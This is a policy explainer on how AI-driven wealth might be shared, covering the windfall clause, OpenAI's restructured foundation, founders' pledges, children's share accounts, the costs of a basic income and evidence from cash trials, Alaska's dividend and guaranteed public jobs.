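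## Could company pledges or individual shareholdings spread the gains?

AI companies could promise to give away part of their profits, or each person could own shares in them directly. Unlike a public fund, neither approach puts the government in charge of the shares.

### The windfall clause

The best-known design for a company pledge is the windfall clause. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI firms sign a binding contract, long before any of them becomes enormously profitable, to donate part of any profits that are very large relative to the world economy. Their illustrative scale works like income-tax brackets:

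| Yearly profit before tax, as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion, for a total of $488 billion, or just under 10 per cent of its profit. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything, and they found no firm in history that would have reached the 20 per cent bracket.

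The brackets apply to each company separately, so the total payment depends heavily on how concentrated AI profits are. If world output is $120 trillion and AI profits equal a tenth of that, a single company earning all the profits would owe about $2.2 trillion, or $265 for each person in the world. Ten companies earning equal shares would owe $108 billion between them, or $13 per person. If competition pushed AI prices so low that no company made large profits, none of them would owe anything.

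### Why would a company sign?

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a company that signs the pledge to win goodwill, attract researchers who care about ethics and face less risk that governments will seize its assets. These benefits begin at signing, even if the payments never come due.

An earlier version of the proposal, also called *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), considers a firm with a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Using a discount rate of roughly 10 per cent, it puts the expected cost at about $650 million in today's money, though a rate of exactly 10 per cent gives closer to $1 billion. At that rate, a firm with a 10 per cent chance of owing the same annual amount starting in ten years would face an expected cost of almost $190 billion. The clause is therefore cheap only for companies that are far from a windfall, and the leading AI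 companies may no longer be far from one.

Some theoretical work is more encouraging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies competing to develop transformative AI and finds that they often gain by joining a windfall clause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes almost everything, so each company deploys its AI early for fear of coming second. The incentive to deploy early disappears if rivals split the prize equally.

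The paper presenting the second model suggests a windfall clause as a way to split the prize, but the clause proposed in 2020 doesn't suit that purpose well. Under that clause, the winner pays the public and keeps most of the profit, so the losing company still gets almost nothing. A contract in which rivals shared profits with each other would be closer to the model, although competition law might forbid it.

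### Would the promise hold?

Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest but courts rarely overturn their charitable gifts. The gifts must be reasonable, and judges use the federal limit on tax-deductible donations, 10 per cent of a company's taxable income, as a guide. A windfall payment could be well above that limit.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signed. They compare it to share options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay at a company investors had valued at only $100 million earlier that year, but the options were worth far less when he received them. The argument is sensible, though no court has tested it on a windfall clause, and it gets weaker the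 longer a company waits to sign.

Pledges may also be hard to enforce. English courts, for example, generally won't order someone to keep a promise if they received nothing in return. They could award damages instead, but a judge who thought a windfall unlikely might award very little. A company that broke the contract just before its profits rose sharply could save far more than it paid in damages.

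The contract can block some obvious ways for a company to avoid paying. It can cover the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it is based. Paying the money out as dividends first would be illegal if the company couldn't then meet its debt under the clause. Selling the AI to another company wouldn't avoid the obligation if the price reflected the AI's full value, because the proceeds would count as profit. But a company could still license its technology cheaply to an outsider before anyone knew what it was worth.

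Reinvestment is a harder problem. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company earns $2.4 trillion in profit, so it owes $251 billion. If it spends half of its profit on immediately deductible research, its payment drops to $11 billion, and its shareholders own whatever the research produces. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on the company's stock-market value instead, or having it hand over shares once it passes a threshold. Shares would give the recipients a claim on the reinvested profit too.

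The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made a broader objection in 2020, which appears in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He argued that a company that stood to lose $10 trillion could rationally spend nearly that much looking for a loophole, while the people who drafted the clause might have had $10 million. By comparison, McDonald's outspent two activists by less than 1,000 to one in a famously lopsided libel case. Leike's figures overstate the problem for the clause in the table, under which a company with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion, and extra lawyers become less useful after a point. But no contract has ever been challenged by a company with so much to gain.

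Somebody also has to distribute the money, and O'Keefe and colleagues want that distributor to be effective, accountable, legitimate in the public's eyes and acceptable to the companies. They suggest electing some of the decision-makers or letting individuals sue over mismanagement. They also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending, to encourage them to sign. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks argues that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers, giving them another reason to move fast. A fully independent distributor would weaken this objection, but it would also remove one of the managers' reasons to sign.

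### What companies and founders have done

No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

OpenAI dropped the caps in October 2025, and all its owners now hold ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company. It will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The next table compares the two arrangements, assuming the old caps would have totalled $1 trillion.

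| Total paid to all owners over the company's life | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500bn | $0 | $130bn |
| $1tn | $0 | $260bn |
| $10tn | $9tn | $2.6tn, plus any extra shares |

The foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse in the extreme case for which O'Keefe and colleagues designed the windfall clause.

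The OpenAI Foundation held a stake and share rights worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02 per cent of the value of those holdings. In March 2026 it promised $1 billion in grants over the following year, as Beaty (2026) reports in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes an initial commitment of $25 billion, partly for health research. Waiting could leave the foundation with more to give if the shares keep rising, but because nearly all its wealth is in one company, it could also lose much of that wealth before spending it.

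Critics doubt that the foundation is independent. When OpenAI restructured, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation controls the board through a special class of share, so it could sell its entire 26 per cent stake and stay in charge. Selling some shares would make its income safer, but if it sold them all, it would control a company whose profits it no longer shared. California's attorney general approved the restructuring on condition that the foundation keep operating as a genuine charity, and was still investigating OpenAI in July 2026.

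Founders have made personal promises too. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett started, say they will donate more than half their wealth, but the pledge is not legally binding. The Founders Pledge legally commits entrepreneurs to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares. Anthropic's co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Gifts on this scale could do a great deal of good, but the donors choose the causes, and displaced workers have no claim on the money.

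An organisation called the Windfall Trust is preparing governments for large economic disruption from AI. In *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, it presents a guide to possible policies and promises governments further tools. The Trust also published the simulations by Ieong and colleagues, in which a typical rich country's ten-year revenue, minus the cost of supporting displaced workers, falls by as much as 28 per cent. So far the Trust seems to offer research and advice, and to have no AI gains of its own to distribute.

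### Giving everyone shares

Under universal basic capital, each person would own shares or other income-producing assets in their own name. Growiec and colleagues rate it among the policies most likely to bring a lasting reduction in inequality once machines can do all essential work. But they deliberately specify little about people's preferences in their framework, so it can't show whether people would keep the shares they received.

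Letting the public buy shares is not enough to spread the gains. OpenAI raised more than $3 billion from individual investors in its March funding round (OpenAI, 2026), about 0.4 per cent of the company's value. People without savings could not take part.

The United States began giving children a little capital in 2025, when Congress created "Trump accounts". The government deposits $1,000 for each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into low-cost funds that track American share indexes, and children generally can't withdraw any of it before the year they turn 18. If the funds earn 5 per cent a year after inflation, an account is worth

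value at 18 = $1,000 × 1.05¹⁸ + yearly contribution × (1.05¹⁸ − 1) ÷ 0.05

| Family adds each year | Value at 18, before tax |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,400 |
| $600 | $19,300 |
| $5,000 | $143,100 |

A child whose family can't contribute ends up with enough to help with a few months' rent, while a child from a rich family could have 60 times as much. Even if AI raised the return to 10 per cent a year, the government's deposit would grow to only about $5,600. The index funds also miss any value AI companies gain before they go public.

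Replacing a meaningful part of a wage would take far more money. An 18-year-old needs $250,000 to draw $10,000 a year at 4 per cent, which would require a deposit of about $104,000 at birth. Providing that for the roughly 3.6 million babies born in America each year would cost about $375 billion annually, slightly more than the yearly payout Bernie Sanders expects from public ownership of half the AI industry. Deposits at birth also wouldn't help a 45-year-old who lost her job next year.

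### Foreigners, governments and early sales

| | Windfall clause | Personal shares | Public fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it pay people in other countries? | Yes, if the contract says so | Usually only the country's own people | Usually only the country's own people |
| What could a government do? | Tax the profit first | Stop new deposits or take over the accounts | Spend the fund or change its rules |
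| Can poorer people sell too early? | No | Yes, unless the law prevents it | No |

The clause's payments abroad would matter most to countries that import AI, since they usually can't tax the provider's profit. But O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company might owe less under the clause if its taxes and donations together became too heavy. The company's home government could then tax it more and keep money that would otherwise have gone abroad.

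Personal accounts give millions of people a reason to resist seizure, but governments sometimes seize them anyway, as Argentina did when it nationalised private pension accounts in 2008. Britain gave children born from September 2002 at least £250 in a Child Trust Fund. A new government ended the scheme for children born from January 2011 but left existing accounts in place. Hundreds of thousands of young adults have never claimed theirs. People who already own individual shares may therefore be fairly well protected, but those still waiting to receive them may not be.

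One serious danger is that people will sell their shares early. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, many quickly sold them for cash, and ownership of industry became highly concentrated. Selling can still be sensible for someone poor. If a woman has $2,000 in shares that earn 5 per cent and owes $2,000 on a credit card at 20 per cent, selling the shares to pay off the debt saves her about $300 a year. But if she loses her job to AI ten years later, she will no longer have those shares.

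A government could let people spend the income from their shares but not sell the shares. Congress did something similar in 1971, when it gave Alaska Natives shares in new regional companies and restricted sales. With AI companies, such a rule could leave people with little to spend, since many technology companies pay small dividends or none.

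## Should the public receive cash, services or jobs?

However governments raise money from AI, they still have to decide how to spend it. Norway puts the returns from its oil fund into the ordinary budget, while Alaska pays part of its fund's returns to residents in cash. A wealth tax or a public stake in AI companies could finance either approach.

A public dividend gives everyone an equal share of whatever a public asset earns, however little that is. The size of a universal basic income is instead based on what people need. *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (Hoynes and Rothstein, 2019) defines it as a payment that is large enough to live on, goes to most of the population and shrinks slowly or not at all as people earn more. Governments can also pay only the people who need help most, provide free services such as health care, or subsidise and create jobs.

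### The cost of paying everyone

Dynan and colleagues consider paying each American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person. This would cost over $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. The table compares this with smaller payments, including one from Kearney and Mogstad's *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019) and one from Hoynes and Rothstein.

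| Yearly payment | Yearly cost | Fund needed at a 4% payout |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to everyone | $0.34tn | $8.6tn |
| $10,000 to each adult | $2.5tn | $63tn |
| $12,000 to each adult | $3.0tn | $75tn |
| $15,000 to everyone | $5.1tn | $128tn |

The $1,000 dividend would need a fund almost four times the size of Norway's. The $15,000 payment would need one worth far more than all listed American companies, whose combined value was roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025. A public fund could therefore pay a useful dividend, but it couldn't finance a basic income unless AI made capital much more valuable.

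Taxes could finance a universal cash payment. Its $5 trillion cost would then overstate the burden, because most people would pay back some or all of what they received. Personal income in the United States is about 80 per cent of GDP, so an extra flat tax of 20 per cent on all of it would cover the cost if people earned as much as before.

| Adult's yearly income | Payment | Extra tax | Net gain or loss |
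|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $15,000 | $0 | +$15,000 |
| $30,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 | +$9,000 |
| $75,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 | −$25,000 |

A government could achieve the same result as a universal $15,000 payment funded by an extra 20 per cent income tax with a negative income tax, an idea the economist Milton Friedman promoted in 1962. It would pay $15,000 to people with no income, reduce the payment by 20 cents for each dollar they earned, and tax only people earning more than $75,000. This would look much cheaper in the budget because the government would not pay high earners and then tax the money back. The extra 20 per cent tax is therefore a better measure of the burden than the universal payment's $5 trillion gross cost. It is still a very large increase, given that a flat income tax of about 31 per cent could replace all existing American taxes.

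Growth would make the payment easier to afford, reducing its cost from about 16 per cent of GDP today to 8 per cent if the economy doubled in size. By then, though, people might need more than $15,000 to live decently.

### What happens to existing benefits

Some supporters want a basic income to replace other benefits. Hoynes and Rothstein calculated who received American benefits in 2016, leaving out health insurance and adjusting for household size.

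| Type of household | Average benefits per person |
|---|---|
| Includes someone aged 62 or over, no children | $12,600 |
| Includes a disabled person, no children or older people | $8,000 |
| Includes children | $2,200 |
| None of these | $500 |

Replacing existing benefits with an equal basic income would shift much of the money from older and disabled people to healthy working-age adults. If the basic income also replaced public health insurance, the average older person would lose more than a third of their total benefits. If the government kept its pension and health programmes and abolished its other benefits, the savings would cover only about a fifth of the cost of paying each adult $12,000.

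The same figures show how poorly the current system would protect people who lost their jobs to AI. A healthy 45-year-old without children can expect very little support once her unemployment insurance runs out. Some of the support for parents depends on having a job. In 2017 the earned income tax credit was worth up to about $5,500 a year to a family with two children, but a family with no earnings got nothing from it. Parents left without any work would therefore lose the credit as well as their wages.

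A basic income would fill this gap, but a payment to people without work would do so for much less money, at least at first. The next table assumes a workforce of 170 million and a public job that costs $50,000 a year, including supplies and supervision.

| Policy | Yearly cost if 10 million people lose their jobs | Yearly cost if 85 million do |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 for each of them | $0.15tn | $1.3tn |
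| A public job for each of them | $0.5tn | $4.3tn |
| $15,000 for everyone | $5.1tn | $5.1tn |

In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, employment falls by roughly ten million. Paying everyone would then cost more than 30 times as much as paying only the people who lost work. That ratio would drop to about four if half the workforce lost their jobs.

Payments targeted at people with low incomes can reduce what they gain from working. If a benefit shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone who takes a part-time job paying $10,000 ends up only $5,000 better off. Until 1996, the main American cash benefit for poor families shrank by at least 66 cents per dollar earned, and for most of its history by the full dollar. A benefit only for people who lost their jobs to AI would be hard to administer, because officials would struggle to tell whether AI, foreign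 competition or bad management was responsible.

Wage insurance avoids some of this. Until 2022, an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total. A translator whose pay fell from $50,000 to $30,000 would have reached that limit after one year. Dynan and colleagues cite research which found that eligible workers were more likely to find another job, but wage insurance does nothing for people who can't find one.

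### Does cash make people work less?

The best American trial suggests that giving people cash moderately reduces how much they work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with an average household income of about $29,900. A randomly chosen third received $1,000 a month for three years, and the others received $50 a month.

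The larger payments reduced the share of people in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours less a week. For each extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. A typical household received $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, earned about $3,200 less, and ended up about $8,200 better off. Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure, and they didn't find better jobs. They reported greater well-being than the control group in the first year, but not after that.

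Employment results were better in smaller trials. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. The organisation campaigns for such payments and has funded some of the pilots. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) also finds an average increase in employment of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised trials. But half of those trials paid 151 people or fewer, and on average more than a third of participants dropped out. In the four largest trials, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The large trials deserve more weight, and their result is close to what Vivalt and colleagues found.

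Alaska's dividend provides evidence about a permanent payment to everyone. Because the dividend covers the whole state, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, an average of other states weighted to closely match Alaska before payments began in 1982. The dividend had no effect on the share of people in work, but it raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points.

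"The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers" suggests that Alaska's annual dividend had two opposing effects on employment that roughly cancelled out. Studies of lottery winners imply that the extra income should have lowered employment by 1.7 percentage points, while the spending it paid for should have raised employment by about 1 point. The remaining gap of 0.7 points is small enough for a comparison between Alaska and other states to miss. But the boost from spending depends on where the money comes from. Alaska's fund earns its returns mostly outside the state, so the dividend brings new money into local shops. A national basic income financed by taxes would first take much of that money from other people. Alaska's dividend has also usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, far too little to live on.

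### Why the trials say little about an economy without jobs

All this evidence comes from places where people could find work. During the trial by Vivalt and colleagues, wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly. The trial shows how many people choose to work less when jobs are available, which matters much less if AI leaves people unable to find work.

Suppose 100 people want to work and employers have jobs for all of them. If four stop working because they receive a basic income, the economy loses four workers. But if employers have only 60 jobs and four workers leave, four unemployed people can replace them, and output hardly changes. Dynan and colleagues therefore suggest that a smaller supply of labour might not worry governments much when jobs are scarce, and could even help by leaving more of the remaining jobs for the people who want them most.

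It is harder to know how people would live on the payment alone, perhaps for decades. Most households in the trial still earned wages, and the $12,000 topped these up. Vivalt and colleagues report that participants knew when the money would stop, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs. Their neighbours also still went to work, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund the trial. A permanent national scheme would change all of this, as well as rents and attitudes to unemployment. Hoynes and Rothstein predicted in 2019 that pilots would do little to resolve the main questions about a basic income, and seven years of trials have largely proved them right.

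During a transition in which AI has replaced some workers but employers still need the rest, the effect of cash payments on work matters because the government needs the remaining workers' taxes. A dividend linked to AI profits has an advantage here because it would start small, while most people still had jobs, and grow as more income went to capital.

### Alaska's dividend in the budget disputes

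A dividend could also protect people politically, by giving every voter a reason to defend the fund that pays it. Alaskans created their fund in 1976, after legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million. In 1999, when politicians asked whether they could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, more than four in five voters said no.

The payments proved less secure. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on an annual decision by the legislature and the governor, even though state law sets a formula for it. In 2018 legislators also began spending the fund's earnings on public services, without agreeing on how much should go to dividends.

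They have argued about it almost every year since. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 by promising full dividends. He vetoed $130 million of the state university's funding to help balance the budget, then settled for smaller cuts after facing a campaign to remove him from office. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high, and $1,000 in 2025, according to the US Senate bill that would create Bernie Sanders's AI fund. The 2025 payment bought about as much as the smallest dividend ever, $331 in 1984.

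Cutting the dividend works like a tax that takes the same amount from everyone. A cut of $1,000 per person costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10 per cent of a $40,000 income but 1 per cent of a $400,000 income. Alaska has no state income tax, and introducing one would have cost its richest residents much more than the smaller dividend did. Poor residents had an equal stake in the fund but too little influence to stop the state from balancing its budget largely at their expense.

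Sanders's fund would have a similar weakness, since Congress would have to approve each year's spending. Putting the dividend in the constitution would make it safer, but would also force the government to cut services or raise taxes whenever money was short, even if most people would prefer a smaller dividend to worse schools.

### Paying the money out and taxing some of it back

In 2011 Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, proposed a scheme called "oil to cash" for countries with new resource wealth. The government would pay oil revenue directly to citizens and then tax part of it back. Suppose it receives $1,000 per person and needs $400 for schools and roads. It could keep the $400 and pay everyone $600, or pay everyone $1,000 and collect $400 in tax. The budget is the same either way, but with the tax, people see the $400 as their own money and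 may watch more closely how officials spend it.

In the experiment in Indonesian villages, people who paid tax monitored officials more than people whose village had a windfall, which gives the idea some support. The scheme could also be fairer than Alaska's cuts, because the tax could take $700 from a rich person and nothing from a poor one.

However, people can't threaten to withhold a tax that the government deducts before it sends them the money. Oil to cash might make voters more attentive, but they would still need fair elections and independent courts to act on what they saw. The policy would also work only if politicians paid out the full amount, and Alaska's experience shows how tempting it is to keep some.

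### When services work better than cash

Equal cash payments suit needs that are roughly equal, such as food. They work badly for illness, because a few people need very expensive care and most need little. Suppose one person in 100 needs treatment that costs $200,000. For the same money, the government can pay for the treatment or give all 100 people $2,000 each, which would leave the sick person $198,000 short.

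Private insurance could solve this problem, but it would take much of a basic income. In 2025, the average employer health plan for one person in the United States cost about $9,300, which would leave $5,700 of a $15,000 payment for everything else. Many Americans get their insurance through work, so mass job losses would leave them without coverage. Dynan and colleagues expect this to increase the pressure for public insurance.

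Cash also can't create things that are in short supply. If 100 families want to live in a town with 90 homes, giving each family $15,000 mostly raises rents, and ten families still have to live elsewhere. Building ten more homes would help them more. AI could make some goods very cheap while housing in popular places stayed scarce, so landlords could collect much of a basic income through higher rents unless governments also allowed more building.

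Cash is most useful when people's needs differ in ways that officials can't see. One family may need a car repair and another a winter coat. Cash also makes people less dependent on how well a particular public agency works. If AI lets governments offer good tutoring or medical advice at almost no cost, they could provide both to everyone and still have money left for a cash dividend. But services that need many human workers would remain expensive, because pay in those jobs tends to rise with pay elsewhere.

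### Guaranteed jobs

Many people value jobs for more than the income. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Dynan and colleagues report that 67 per cent thought a world without traditional jobs would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, and 21 per cent thought it would be mostly good. When asked how people should get an income, 39 per cent chose a public programme that paid wages to anyone who wanted a job, and 31 per cent chose a universal monthly payment. Only 6 per cent wanted neither, and 24 per cent weren't sure.

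In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, which first published the survey, Ramamurti adds that consistent Democrats leaned towards a basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred guaranteed jobs. Ramamurti, a former adviser to President Biden, concludes that politicians should work out what a job guarantee would look like. But the eight-point lead is modest with so many people undecided, and the question didn't mention the cost or explain what work would be left to do.

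The government could start by making it cheaper for companies to employ people. Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 per cent. A worker who costs $50,000 would then cost $42,500, which would save her job if AI could do the work for $45,000 but not if it could do it for $20,000. As AI got cheaper, the subsidy needed to save her job would approach her whole salary, until the government could hire her itself for about the same money.

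Large-scale public hiring has a precedent in the Works Progress Administration, which employed about 3 million Americans in the 1930s, or 6 per cent of the labour force. The same share today would be about 10 million people. Many of those workers built roads and public buildings, but construction now relies much more on machinery and skilled labour. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people would suit a modern programme better. Care work needs little equipment, some of it needs few specific skills, and many families can't afford as much care as they would like.

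Care work also has a political advantage over a payment or an invented job, because it gives people bargaining power. A strike by people doing work that nobody needs would harm no one, whereas millions of families would notice immediately if carers stopped work. Carers would keep that power only as long as people still wanted care from humans. An unreliable carer can also do harm, so the programme would have to turn away or retrain applicants who were bad at the work, which conflicts with guaranteeing a job to anyone who wants one.

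Paid work may matter less to people's well-being if fewer people expect to have it. The experiment in refugee camps found that a job improved well-being more than cash did, but German data suggest that part of the benefit comes from meeting social expectations. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, whose research Dynan and colleagues cite, found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they still had no job. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied as before. Governments could therefore lower the retirement age as jobs became scarce, which would free some positions for younger people and let older people stop looking for work without feeling that they had failed.
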